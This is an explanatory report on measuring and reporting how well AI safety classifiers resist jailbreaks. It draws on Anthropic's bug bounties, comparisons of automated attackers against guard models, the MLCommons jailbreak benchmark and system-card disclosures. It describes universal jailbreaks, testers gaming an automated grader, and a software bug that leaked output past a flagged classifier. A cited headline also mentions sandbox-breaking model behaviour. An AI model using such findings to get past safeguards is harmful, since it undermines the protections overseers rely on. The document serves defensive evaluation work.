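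In Anthropic's tests of its Constitutional Classifiers, an automated grader compared each answer with a checklist of key information taken from an unprotected model's answers. An answer passed if it scored at least half as well as the unprotected model's. Some testers learned to satisfy the checklist without getting much useful help. When the researchers read high-scoring answers, they found that many gave too little context for anyone to act on. *Constitutional Classifiers* concludes that the grading was a weaker point than the classifiers. A person should therefore read every apparent success.

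Testers usually have less time than a determined attacker. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) suggests giving them advantages to compensate, such as full knowledge of the safeguards or a loosened threshold. A test with a loosened threshold measures a weaker system than the live one, so its results need to be reported separately. But if testers fail even then, the developer has some evidence of a safety margin. The paper also recommends keeping the testers separate from the team that builds the defences, so the two groups are less likely to share blind spots.

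### One guard model and two attackers

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested the same safeguards against two automated attackers with the same objective. The first was a search program that tried a median of 720 candidate prompts for each harmful request. The second was a language model that read each reply and revised its prompt, trying a median of 24 candidates. The table shows how often each attacker succeeded against Vicuna.

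| Safeguard | Search program | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% |
| Guard model | 3% | 19% |
| Instruction that encourages refusal | 75% | 7% |
| Voting method | 65% | 19% |

Against attacks by the language model, the guard model reduced the success rate only from 22 to 19 percent, while the refusal instruction reduced it to 7 percent. A tester who used only the search program would conclude instead that the guard model was nearly sufficient and the refusal instruction was useless.

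The researchers attribute the guard model's worse result to differences in the kinds of prompt the two attackers write. The number of tries can't explain it, because the language model made about a thirtieth as many as the other attacker. Chance is also unlikely to explain it, since three repetitions gave 22, 17 and 19 percent. Because the number of tries differed so much, the lower figures elsewhere in the last column don't show that the language model is the weaker attacker in general.

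A report that the guard model lets through 3 percent of attacks should also name the attacker, the attacker's budget, and the target model, because the figure applies only to that combination. A tester with resources for one more run will usually learn more from a different kind of attacker than from more attempts by the same one.

### The human tests of Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has paid people to attack successive versions of its Constitutional Classifiers. In each of the three tests below, testers looked for a universal jailbreak that would make a protected Claude model answer a set of questions about dangerous weapons or materials.

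| | Invited bounty | Public challenge | Final 2026 design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers | 405 invited, 183 active | 339 participants | Bounty participants |
| Estimated effort | 4,720 hours (3,242 to 7,417) | About 3,700 hours, over 300,000 chats | 1,736 hours, about 198,000 attempts |
| Questions | 10 | 8, on chemical weapons | 8 |
| Help for testers | Told which answers passed, with one retry | Automated grader they could use repeatedly | Sample questions and grading checklists |
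| Largest single reward | $15,000 | $20,000 | $35,000 |
| Result | No universal jailbreak | One universal jailbreak | No universal jailbreak |

The range for the invited bounty is a 90 percent confidence interval. Anthropic usually gives the effort as "over 3,000 hours", based on the lower end of that range. The researchers counted people as active if they sent at least 15 prompts and the classifiers blocked them at least three times.

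The testers in that bounty submitted 113 reports. None contained answers to all ten questions at half the detail an unprotected model would give, but nine contained answers to more than six. When the researchers required full detail, no report contained answers to more than five questions, and the most successful tester got answers to only six across all their reports. Only four reports contained an answer to the hardest question, while more than 30 contained an answer to the easiest, so a different choice of questions could have changed the result considerably.

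One report at first seemed to contain a universal jailbreak. The researchers then found a bug in the surrounding software that let testers receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged the response. They excluded the report because the classifier itself had worked. Excluding it is reasonable for a claim about the classifier, but not for a claim about the whole system, because a real attacker would have received the harmful text.

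The public challenge ran from 3 to 10 February 2025. According to Anthropic, nobody got past all eight questions in the first five days, but four entrants did in the last two. One entrant, a team of two, used a universal jailbreak. Anthropic considered another entrant's strategy a borderline case, and the other two entrants' strategies didn't meet its definition of a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid the four entrants a total of $55,000.

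Some conditions of the challenge made the task easier than a real attack. Participants quickly learned from the grader whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have to try out the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas it could update a live system after noticing a weakness. But a real attacker can keep going for longer than a week.

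Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* says that a bug bounty on the first-generation system found one universal jailbreak. That bounty appears to be the public challenge, since the earlier invited bounty found none.

For the 2026 paper, Cunningham and colleagues red-teamed four designs and counted "high-risk vulnerabilities", meaning attacks that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of the eight questions. Testers found 13 in the rebuilt first-generation system, two in the system with a single exchange classifier, five in the first two-stage system (in 569,000 attempts), and one in the final design.

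Four of the 13 attacks on the rebuilt first-generation system answered all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours' work by the testers' own estimates. One attack on the single exchange classifier also answered all eight, after 100 hours. No bounty participant managed this against the first two-stage system, but experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it with automated tools and substantial effort. The bounty result evidently depended on who was testing and which tools they had.

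The final design had the lowest discovery rate, at 0.005 per thousand attempts, but one discovery in 198,000 attempts is too few to estimate the rate precisely. At the rebuilt first-generation system's rate, the same number of attempts would produce 3.7 discoveries on average, with about a 12 percent chance of one or none. At the first two-stage system's rate, that chance is about 48 percent. The final design may well be the strongest of the four, but these counts alone don't establish that.

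The researchers also point out that the one discovery took 30 hours, longer than the fastest discovery in any other system. That comparison favours a system with few discoveries, because the fastest of 13 discoveries will usually take less time than a single discovery.

### Why the three tests are not directly comparable

The prototype in the invited bounty refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic, so blocking attacks was much easier with it than with the final design. The three results therefore don't simply show that Anthropic's classifiers held, then failed, then held again.

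The criteria also changed. The invited bounty found no universal jailbreak, but nine reports answered more than six of its ten questions, and some of those might have counted as high-risk vulnerabilities under the definition that Cunningham and colleagues used in 2026.

Even within the 2026 paper, the conditions varied. Before testing the two-stage designs, the researchers replaced four of the eight questions and gave testers the four old ones, along with their grading checklists. They also raised the top reward and paid less for attacks that answered only a few questions. Better preparation and a larger top reward should make testers more effective, but the new questions may have been easier or harder. A direct comparison would need the same questions, rewards and criteria, with testers assigned at random to each system.

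### Measuring effort when some testers fail

The simplest measures of effort are the time or number of attempts before a tester's first success, and the share of testers who succeed within the limit. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) uses a curve for each tester that relates time spent to the number of harmful requests fulfilled. These curves also show partial progress by testers who never meet the full criterion.

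An estimate of the effort needed for a successful attack must include the hours of testers who failed. Suppose ten testers each have up to 40 hours. Three succeed, after 10, 20 and 30 hours. Two give up after 15 hours, and five reach the limit. The successful testers took 20 hours on average, but that average leaves out 230 of the 290 hours worked. Dividing all 290 hours by the three successes gives one success per 97 hours or so.

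The tester can also estimate how many similar testers would succeed within 40 hours. The Kaplan–Meier method, common in medical research, multiplies the shares of remaining testers who continue without success each time someone succeeds. Ten testers were still working just before the first success, seven before the second and six before the third:

9/10 × 6/7 × 5/6 = 0.64.

The Kaplan–Meier estimate is therefore that about 36 percent would succeed within 40 hours. A simple count gives 30 percent because it treats the two who gave up as failures, whereas Kaplan–Meier treats them as if they would have done as well as those who continued. People often quit because they are making no progress, so the true share is probably between the two figures. The median time to success can only be reported as more than 40 hours.

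If no attack succeeds, the report should state the limits of the search. When Alotaibi and Ahmed's attacker failed in all 300 attempts on the seven-safeguard stack around Llama-2, they reported finding no successful attack within their budget, rather than claiming that the attack success rate was zero.

When no human tester succeeds, it helps to calculate what share of similar people still might. None of the 183 active testers in Anthropic's invited bounty found a universal jailbreak. If they were a random sample of a larger group, up to 1.6 percent of that group might still succeed with similar effort, at 95 percent confidence. In the public challenge, one of 339 participants succeeded, or about 0.3 percent. The two results are therefore statistically compatible, although the systems differed.

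Such shares also depend on whom the organiser counts. Anthropic's chart of the public challenge shows 339 people passed the first question, so the total of 339 participants probably excludes anyone who failed it.

Estimates of hours and attempts have similar problems. For the invited bounty, Anthropic estimated hours by dividing time into intervals and counting those in which a tester sent at least one prompt. It chose the interval length to match the hours reported by 69 testers, who may have overstated them. Counting attempts avoids this problem, but a script that repeats weak attacks can lower the number of discoveries per attempt even if the filter hasn't improved.

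The attempt counts in the 2026 paper include only people for whom the classifiers refused more than 5 percent of prompts. This cutoff excludes people who used the free access for ordinary work, but it could also exclude a skilled tester who rarely triggered a refusal.

### Repairing a filter and retesting it

After a successful attack, the developer may retrain the classifier, lower its threshold or change how the system acts on flags. The tester should first run a paired retest, sending the same prompts to the old and repaired versions with everything else unchanged. In an invented example, 30 of 1,000 attack prompts succeeded before the repair.

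| | Succeeds after repair | Fails after repair | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeded before repair | 8 | 22 | 30 |
| Failed before repair | 6 | 964 | 970 |
| Total | 14 | 986 | 1,000 |

The repair stopped 22 of the 30 earlier successes, but six prompts that had failed now succeed, so the attack success rate fell from 3 percent to 1.4 percent. A developer who reported only the 22 would leave out the six new successes.

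To check whether chance could explain the improvement, the tester looks at the 28 prompts whose outcome changed. If the repair had no effect, each would be equally likely to have changed in either direction, and the chance of a split at least as uneven as 22 to 6 would be about 0.4 percent. This result, from an exact McNemar test, is strong evidence of a real change on these prompts if they are reasonably independent. The evidence is much weaker if the 22 are variations on two or three harmful requests.

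A tester who resends only the 30 successful prompts will overestimate the repair, because some would fail the second time anyway. If repeated runs had the 0.62 correlation that Alotaibi and Ahmed found for their attack, only about 19 of the 30 would succeed again on an unchanged system, and the tester would mistake the other 11 or so failures for repairs. Running all 1,000 prompts again avoids this error because it also counts the roughly 11 prompts that would succeed for the first time.

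The paired result doesn't show whether the repair works on attacks the developer hasn't seen. To find out, the tester writes 1,000 new prompts with the same mix of topics and kinds of attack. If 27 succeed against the repaired version, the rate is 2.7 percent, close to the original 3 percent and nearly twice the 1.4 percent on the old prompts. In that case, the filter has probably mostly learned the old prompts.

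That conclusion depends on the fresh prompts being about as difficult as the old ones. The developer should keep the old version so that the tester can run the fresh prompts on it too. If 45 of them succeed against the old version and 27 against the new one, the repair helped against unfamiliar attacks. If the numbers are 28 and 27, it made almost no difference against them.

A complete retest also includes people or programs that can adapt to the repair. The tester who found the original weakness is a good choice, because a real attacker with the same knowledge would start by changing the attack that used to work. New testers should join too, since the original tester may keep looking in the same place.

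Once the developer has used a set of attacks to repair a filter, the tester can no longer use that set to measure how well the filter handles new attacks, but can still use it to check that old weaknesses don't return in later versions. Before a product's release, the tester can disclose only some of the successful strategies at first, test the repair on the others, and then disclose those too. If the product is already live, it is safer to disclose everything at once.

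### Rechecking legitimate requests

A repair may stop attacks only by making the filter flag more of everything, so the tester should also run the same legitimate requests through the old and repaired versions. Suppose the old version flags 10 of 10,000 requests and the repaired one flags 24, with 8 flagged by both. The repair has removed 2 false positives and added 16, raising the false positive rate from 0.1 to 0.24 percent. If the repair had no effect on the false positive rate, a split at least this uneven would have only about a 0.1 percent chance of occurring, according to a McNemar test.

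If the repair targeted a particular disguise or topic, the tester should add new harmless requests that involve it and report their false positive rate separately. The developer can then decide whether the reduction in successful attacks is worth flagging more harmless requests.

When a developer retrains a classifier to reduce false positives, as Anthropic did for biology questions on Fable 5, the tester also needs to rerun the attacks, because the new version may miss some that the old one caught.

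### When to run a new test

A test result goes out of date when the system or its attackers change. The tester and developer should agree in advance which changes call for a new test and how large each test should be.

| Change | Minimum retest |
|---|---|
| New model behind the same filters | Filter-off or log-only run, then an adaptive test of the whole system |
| Retrained classifier or new threshold | Paired retest of attacks and legitimate requests, then fresh prompts |
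| New language, file type or tool | New attacks and legitimate requests that use it |
| New server software or a different action on flags | Check that flags still lead to the right action in every product |
| Credible report of a jailbreak | Reproduction of the reported attack, then a search for related ones |
| No known change since the last test, after an agreed period | Adaptive test with at least some new testers |

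Anthropic's second invited bounty combined several of these changes. Anthropic (2025) announced in May 2025 that participants would test an updated version of its classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet before Anthropic released them publicly. It brought back testers from the first bounty and recruited new ones. The programme was due to end on 18 May, and on 22 May Anthropic moved the participants to a new bounty that tested the classifiers on Claude Opus 4.

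Changes to server software are easy to overlook because they leave the model and classifiers untouched. Cunningham and colleagues report that software bugs created effective jailbreaks during development and human red-teaming. A retest that sends saved text directly to the classifier would miss such bugs, so at least some prompts should go through the complete product.

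## Comparing ways to report the results

Once every attempt has a code and a grade, the tester has to summarise the log for people who will never read it. In the example with 1,000 attack prompts, 300 prompts draw harmful responses with both filters off, and 30 harmful responses reach the attacker with both filters on. These counts support the headlines "97 percent safe", "a tenfold reduction" and "30 harmful answers delivered", which leave very different impressions.

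The table compares five forms of report.

| Form of report | What it reveals | What it hides | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single attack success rate | How often the tested attacks beat the whole system | Whether the model or the filters stopped the rest | Tracking one system over time with the same prompts |
| Paired results, with and without filters | How much harm the filters prevented | Which filter prevented it | Judging how far safety depends on the filters |
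| Stage-by-stage count | Where each attempt ended | How an attacker would respond to a block | Deciding what to repair |
| Effort to defeat the system | The time, attempts or money that a success takes | How much harm a success would cause | Judging protection against persistent attackers |
| Safety case (a structured argument that the evidence meets a stated requirement) | Why the developer considers the system safe enough, and on what assumptions | Weak assumptions, if readers see only the conclusion | Deciding whether to release a system |

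None of these forms automatically includes the false positive rate, so the tester has to add it.

### Three headlines from one test

The figure "97 percent safe" is 100 percent minus the attack success rate. By the same reasoning, the model with no filters is "70 percent safe", because 700 of the 1,000 attacks fail. Weak attacks also inflate the figure, so adding 1,000 prompts that never work would make the same system "98.5 percent safe". "3 percent of these attacks succeeded" is a better headline because it prompts readers to ask which attacks were used.

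"A tenfold reduction" compares the 30 percent success rate without filters to the 3 percent rate with them. Only the 270 harmful responses that the filters stopped count toward this reduction. A fall from 10 harmful responses to 1 is also tenfold, so the report should give both rates as well as the ratio. The ratio also doesn't show how much each filter contributed.

"30 harmful answers delivered" is the last line of a stage-by-stage count:

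| Stage | Receives | Result | Left to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input filter | 1,000 attack prompts | Blocks 800 | 200 prompts |
| Model | 200 prompts | Gives 80 harmless responses | 120 harmful responses |
| Output filter | 120 harmful responses | Blocks 90 | 30 harmful responses |

This form is the most useful to a developer. Combined with the log-only run, it shows that the input filter passes 20 percent of all the attacks but 40 percent (120 of 300) of those that would work on the model. Neither of the other headlines shows that the filter is worse at stopping the attacks that matter most.

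A headline count of harmful answers means little without the number of attempts. If 1,000 prompts produce 30 harmful answers, 10,000 similar prompts would produce about 300. The report should also state the number of different requests behind the 30 answers, because they could come from 30 requests or from one request disguised in 30 ways.

### How precise the 3 percent is

Another 1,000 prompts of the same kind probably wouldn't produce exactly 30 successes. A 95 percent confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, calculated by a method that captures the true rate about 95 percent of the time. For a measured rate p from n independent prompts, one common version, the Wilson interval, is

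(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where z is 1.96. With p = 0.03 and n = 1,000, the interval runs from about 2.1 to 4.3 percent. Three successes in 100 prompts give the same 3 percent rate, but an interval from 1.0 to 8.5 percent.

The "tenfold" figure is uncertain too. The filters let through 30 of the 300 harmful responses, or 10 percent, with an interval of about 7 to 14 percent, so the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from sevenfold to fourteenfold.

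These intervals are too narrow if the prompts resemble one another. Suppose the 1,000 prompts are 100 requests in ten disguises each, and the outcomes for versions of the same request have a correlation of 0.3. The prompts then provide about as much information as

1,000 / (1 + 9 × 0.3) = 270

independent prompts, and the interval for the attack success rate widens to 1.5 to 5.8 percent.

A confidence interval applies only to prompts like those in the test. Suppose a new kind of attack succeeds 40 percent of the time and comes to make up a tenth of real attacks. If the rest still succeed 3 percent of the time, the overall rate is 6.7 percent, well outside the original interval. Testing more prompts of the old kinds would narrow the interval but wouldn't make it account for the new attack.

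### The MLCommons benchmark as a paired report

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, from the AI benchmarking consortium MLCommons, is a published example of paired reporting. It pairs plain requests with disguised ones to measure the effect of the attacks, unlike the 1,000-prompt example, which uses paired runs to measure the effect of the filters.

The organisers used 264 harmful requests, 24 in each of 11 areas of harm, and tested eight models whose weights anyone can download. They ran twelve attacks but left one out of the results because the automated grader could not handle it. Unsafe responses rose from 11.08 percent for the plain requests to 18.65 percent under attack. The difference is the benchmark's "resilience gap":

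resilience gap = safe-response rate without attacks − safe-response rate under attack.

The gap averaged 7.57 percentage points across all the models, but about 21 points for the three smaller ones, which implies an average close to zero for the five larger ones. The rate of unsafe responses rose from 1.56 to 16.67 percent for violent crimes and fell from 20.31 to 17.67 percent for sexual content. The 1.56 percent is only 3 of 192 responses, so the size of that rise is uncertain.

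Three of the larger models had negative gaps, meaning that they gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than to plain requests. The organisers warn that a small or negative gap may not mean the model is robust. They suggest several other explanations:

- The model may not have understood the disguised request.
- The grader may not have understood a disguised response.
- The model may have recognised the form of a jailbreak and refused without regard to the request inside it.

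The benchmark's results can't distinguish between these explanations. Disguised harmless requests would show whether a model is refusing because of the disguise itself. A filter that reacts to disguises could also produce a negative gap.

A model with a small gap can still be unsafe. If it gives unsafe responses to 60 percent of requests both with and without an attack, its gap is zero, so readers need both rates.

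### Grades and grader errors

MLCommons also turns each model's rate of unsafe responses into one of five grades. "Excellent" requires a rate of 0.1 percent or less. The other grades depend on the model's rate divided by that of a fixed reference model:

| Grade | Unsafe-response rate compared with the reference |
|---|---|
| Very Good | At most half |
| Good | More than half, but less than 1.5 times |
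| Fair | At least 1.5 times, but less than 3 times |
| Poor | At least 3 times |

The reference is the model that came second among the smaller models on plain requests. A system with a 3 percent rate would be graded "Very Good" if the reference had a rate of 8 percent, "Good" at 4 percent, "Fair" at 2 percent and "Poor" at 1 percent. These grades help a buyer compare systems in the same release, but they can't show whether a system is safe enough for a particular use.

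The grader's errors make the absolute rates hard to interpret. When the organisers compared the grader with human labels on 859 responses, it missed 16.4 percent of the unsafe responses and marked 37.9 percent of the safe ones as unsafe. Those error rates can't apply to the benchmark's own responses, because the measured unsafe rate would then be at least 37.9 percent, and it was only 18.65 percent under attack. The 859 responses must have been harder to grade or different in some other way, so readers can't use the published error rates to correct the results.

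The organisers advise against treating the absolute rates as precise. They argue that the grades are still useful because comparing every model with the same reference removes some of the shared error, though they acknowledge that the error may differ between models. Only 40 of the 859 human labels came from several reviewers, and a single person assigned the rest.

In an earlier release, version 0.5, MLCommons reported a larger average fall in safety, 19.81 percent across 39 text models. The models, requests, attacks and grader all changed between the releases, so the later, smaller fall of 7.57 points doesn't show that models have become safer.

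The newer benchmark also provides little evidence about filters. The organisers ran the eight models through a hosting service, Together AI, and mention no safety classifiers around them, so the figures are best read as results for the models alone. The method can also test complete systems. The organisers expect "guardrailed" systems to resist attacks better, and to do better still when the underlying model is more resistant.

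### Reporting the effort an attacker needs

An adaptive test can show how much effort an attack takes. In the earlier example, ten testers succeeded three times in 290 hours, or about once per 97 hours. The 1,000-prompt test can't show this because its prompts were written in advance.

A report can also express effort as money. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) ranks the safeguards of four leading models by what it would cost an attacker to jailbreak each one reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. FAR.AI, which runs the leaderboard, tested all four under identical conditions. Non-specialists can easily understand a price and compare it with an attacker's likely budget.

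Finding an attack can take much longer than reusing it. A universal jailbreak might take a skilled tester 100 hours to find and a novice five minutes to copy. A report that measures effort should give both times where possible and date them, because the time needed to find an attack can stop mattering as soon as someone publishes it.

To judge effort, readers also need a stated requirement and a model of the attackers. Whether 97 hours is enough depends on who the attackers are, how long they will persist and what they gain by succeeding.

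### Five steps from a requirement to a decision

The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends that developers evaluate safeguards in five steps:

1. State what the safeguards must achieve, which attackers they must resist and what the developer is assuming.
2. List the planned safeguards. Some stop people with access from obtaining harmful output, some keep attackers from getting access, and some keep the other safeguards effective over time.
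3. Gather and document evidence, for example from red-teaming, fixed sets of prompts and automated attacks. Outside organisations should gather some of it or assess what the developer has gathered.
4. Plan regular reassessments, because new jailbreaks may appear after release.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, and write a justification.

The 1,000-prompt test belongs to the third step, and its result has no pass mark until the developer completes the first step. If the requirement is that fewer than 5 percent of a specified kind of attack succeed, an interval of 2.1 to 4.3 percent supports the claim that the system meets it. The same interval is barely relevant to a requirement that a novice can't get usable instructions for a weapon within a month, because a few successes might be all the novice needs.

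The institute also recommends sharing the justification with outside experts and publishing a version of it, with redactions if necessary.

### How a safety case turns effort into risk

The institute worked with several other organisations on *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, which follows these steps for an imaginary developer. The developer wants to show that its assistant adds no more than a set amount of expected harm. It considers novice attackers who have less than $30,000 and are trying to cause large-scale harm.

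Testers first measure how long it takes to get answers to a representative set of harmful requests. During the main test, the developer tells them when it would have banned their accounts, rather than actually banning them, and adds a separate team's estimate of the time needed to get around a ban.

An "uplift model" then converts this effort into risk. Let a be the number of attempts per year, D the average damage from a successful attempt, f(t) the distribution of the time that attackers invest, and p(t) the chance of success after time t. The expected damage per year is

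R = aD ∫₀^∞ p(t) f(t) dt.

The developer calculates R with no assistant, with an unprotected assistant and with the safeguarded assistant. The uplift is R with the safeguarded assistant minus R with no assistant.

The red-team results enter through p(t). Suppose an attacker makes Q requests per day to the unprotected assistant, and evading the safeguards for r requests takes an extra E(r) days. Then

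p_safeguarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q).

In words, the attacker reaches the same chance of success, but E(r) days later. Fewer attackers will persist that long.

As an invented example, suppose there are ten attempts per year. For simplicity, assume that anyone who finishes the work has a 4 percent chance of success and anyone who gives up early has none. With the unprotected assistant, an attacker needs 40 answers at two per day, which takes 20 days. Evading the safeguards adds 30 days.

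| Situation | Days needed | Attackers who persist that long | Expected successes per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 80 | 5% | 0.02 |
| Unprotected assistant | 20 | 50% | 0.20 |
| Safeguarded assistant | 50 | 10% | 0.04 |

The unprotected assistant adds 0.18 successes per year and the safeguarded one adds 0.02. Multiplying each figure by D gives the added damage, which the developer compares with its limit. If a shared universal jailbreak cut the extra time from 30 days to one, the safeguarded assistant would add nearly 0.18 successes per year.

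The result depends heavily on figures that no red-team test can supply. If 20 percent of attackers, rather than 10 percent, would persist for 50 days, the safeguarded assistant adds 0.06 successes per year, three times as many, even though the testers' results are the same.

### Assumptions behind the risk estimate

The uplift model makes six assumptions:

- A novice can succeed only by spending at least two weeks on an attempt.
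- The number of attempts per year is fixed, and they are spread evenly over the year.
- Attempts are independent of one another.
- The assistant affects risk only by changing how much time an attempt takes.
- Attackers make the same requests, in the same order, as they would to an unprotected assistant.
- Attackers need a fixed number of answers per day and gain nothing useful from more.

The paper acknowledges that some of these assumptions are false but argues that a developer can make all of them conservative, so that any error overstates the risk. A developer can easily choose a generously high number of requests per day, but it is harder to allow for attackers who share jailbreaks, because their attempts are not independent.

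The argument also requires the test to represent real use fairly or overstate its risk. The requests must represent what attackers would ask, and the tested safeguards must be no stronger than the live ones. The testers must be more capable than the typical novice, with comparable resources and a strong incentive to succeed. The model must behave during the test as it would after release.

Finally, the developer has to keep testing after release and correct any dangerous weakness within a month. To check whether a month is fast enough, the paper simulates a universal jailbreak that suddenly defeats every safeguard. With its example settings, risk takes three months to pass the limit. The simulation adds three further assumptions:

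- Once the safeguards fail, the assistant behaves like the unprotected one.
- An attacker's progress from then on depends only on their current chance of success and the assistant they are using.
- News of the jailbreak does not change the number or timing of attempts.

The last assumption is doubtful, because a publicised jailbreak could attract people who would not otherwise have tried. A developer could allow for this by rerunning the simulation with the number of attempts rising after the jailbreak appears.

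The paper calls its calculation a "toy model" with very uncertain inputs. It also says this kind of argument is hard to make when a few answers are enough to cause serious harm, or when harm would come faster than the developer could respond. Very cautious inputs don't fully solve the problem, since they may produce constant false alarms.

A safety case has an advantage over the other ways to report the results because a critic can identify the exact assumption they reject and recalculate. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents it as one possible route. A developer might instead show that the model lacks the dangerous ability, or help make the likely targets more resilient.

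### What two system cards disclose

Developers publish many of their safety results in system cards, documents released alongside a new model. The opening summaries of the system cards for two recent models, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, treat safeguards differently.

In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz quotes a statement from OpenAI's summary that the company adjusted the models' refusal boundaries "after observing regressions in jailbreak resistance". He praises OpenAI for admitting this plainly and adds that the change only partly solved the problem. The statement doesn't give the size of the regression or separate the models' own refusals from the effect of the safety classifiers, so readers can't use it to work out an attack success rate for the whole system.

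The summary in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 discusses the classifiers more directly, describing the cyber safeguards as "comparably robust" to those on Claude Fable 5.1. Anthropic has temporarily chosen a wider safety margin against jailbreaks while it works to reduce false positives. It also reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. This could be because the safeguards are strong or because the search was short, and testers may still have found less severe jailbreaks.

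The same summary reports that Opus 5.5, tested as an agent without the additional safeguards Anthropic uses in production, refused malicious requests less often than any other model the company evaluated. Applying this result to the live product would underestimate its protection. The results for the cyber safeguards alone would also tell readers little about the underlying model.

On these points, Anthropic's summary has more information about classifiers, and OpenAI's describes a decline more openly. Both describe the results in words. A single sentence such as "30 of 1,000 attacks succeeded, and the filter flagged 10 of 10,000 legitimate requests" would be short enough for a summary and much more informative than "comparably robust".

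A report that gives results in words rather than numbers can still rank systems. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, its safeguards produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch but are more likely to trigger than Opus 5's. A customer learns which model will interrupt less, but not whether interruptions will affect one request in a hundred or one in ten thousand.

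A percentage change is hard to interpret without the starting rate. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 had about 55 percent fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 in early testing, with drops of about 60 percent for cybersecurity and 40 percent for biology. A 55 percent drop could be from 10 to 4.5 percent of requests or from 0.1 to 0.045 percent. Fewer blocks could also mean fewer false positives, more missed attacks or both. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before, but the evidence needed to show this, attack success rates for both versions on the same attacks, is missing.

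### A one-page model report

The following report uses the 1,000-prompt example and the ten testers from the earlier example of adaptive testing. The other details are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Main finding | 30 of 1,000 attacks delivered harmful content with the filters on (3%, 95% interval 2.1% to 4.3%). With the filters off, 300 did. |
| Configuration and versions | Model 4.1, input classifier 2.3, output classifier 1.7, server software of 3 March. Filter-on, filter-off and log-only runs in a separate copy of the service. 100 parity prompts matched the live service before and after. |
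| Thresholds | Input 0.82, output 0.75. Chosen on separate data to flag at most 0.1% of ordinary requests, and frozen on 1 March. |
| Access and feedback | Accounts exempt from bans. Testers saw flags but not scores. |
| Attacker budget | Fixed test: one attempt per prompt. Adaptive test: ten experienced testers, up to 40 hours each. Three succeeded in 290 hours of work. |
| Missed attacks | The input filter passed 200 of 1,000 attacks (20%), including 120 of the 300 that worked on the model. The output filter missed 30 of the 120 harmful responses it received (25%). |
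| False positives | 10 of 10,000 ordinary requests (0.1%, interval 0.05% to 0.18%). 12 of 200 legitimate security requests (6%, interval 3.5% to 10.2%). |
| Outcome counts | Blocked at input 800, blocked at output 90, refused by the model 55, answered harmlessly 25, delivered harmful 30, cut off midway 0, rerouted 0. |
| Grader checks | Automated grader from another company, with no access to flags. Two people read all 110 delivered responses, disagreed on 4 and settled them by discussion. |
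| Exclusions | No test of account-level enforcement, images or languages other than English. 12 technical errors, all repeated successfully. No prompts dropped. |
| How long the result holds | Until the model, a classifier, a threshold or the server software changes, or someone credibly reports a jailbreak. Six months at most. |

The outcome counts add up to 1,000, so a reader can check that nothing is missing. The entry on false positives reports two groups separately because the combined rate, about 0.2 percent, would hide the filter's effect on security workers.

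A report has to specify the configuration tested, even when two products share a model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says the two share an underlying model, but Fable has stronger cybersecurity and biology safeguards. If a report named only the model, readers would not know which product the attack success rate applied to.

If a test has no filter-off or log-only run, the tester should write "not measured" beside the affected items. Leaving them out would let a reader assume that nothing important was missing.

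### What to withhold and who should still see it

The public version doesn't need the attack prompts, the code that generated them or the harmful responses. It can also leave out the exact thresholds and classifier scores if these would help an attacker, as long as it explains how the developer chose the thresholds and when the developer froze them. The report can describe a weakness in general terms until the developer has fixed it.

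MLCommons does not disclose which attacks it uses, or their prompts and code. It also keeps the models and instructions inside its automated grader private, so that developers can't tune their systems to score well on it. It publishes the scoring rules and the grader's error rates. MLCommons treats each disclosure as irreversible and weighs the worst harm it could realistically cause.

MLCommons also held back each model's results for individual areas of harm, partly because it could not yet give reliable margins of error. However, child-safety experts advised that such results for child sexual exploitation would be valuable to organisations that respond to it, and MLCommons expects to publish them in future releases.

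Every public version should include the main finding, both error rates, the outcome counts, the access and budget, the exclusions and the expiry conditions. Successful attacks must stay in the counts even when their details are secret. Otherwise a developer could report a 3 percent success rate as zero by classifying all 30 successes as too sensitive to disclose. The public version should also list the kinds of material it omits.

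The developer needs the full report to repair the system. At least one outside reviewer with no stake in the result should also see the full report, including the prompts, responses and grading records, and publicly confirm that the short version is accurate. MLCommons reserves its complete evidence for authorised auditors and trusted researchers, and one of its member organisations has already reviewed how it implemented the attacks.

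Developers can also let outside reviewers examine the evidence on site. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announces that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire will independently evaluate the company's model alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The arrangement includes a secure on-site environment and rules on disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. On-site access reduces the risk of a leak, but it protects the public only if reviewers can publish unfavourable conclusions.
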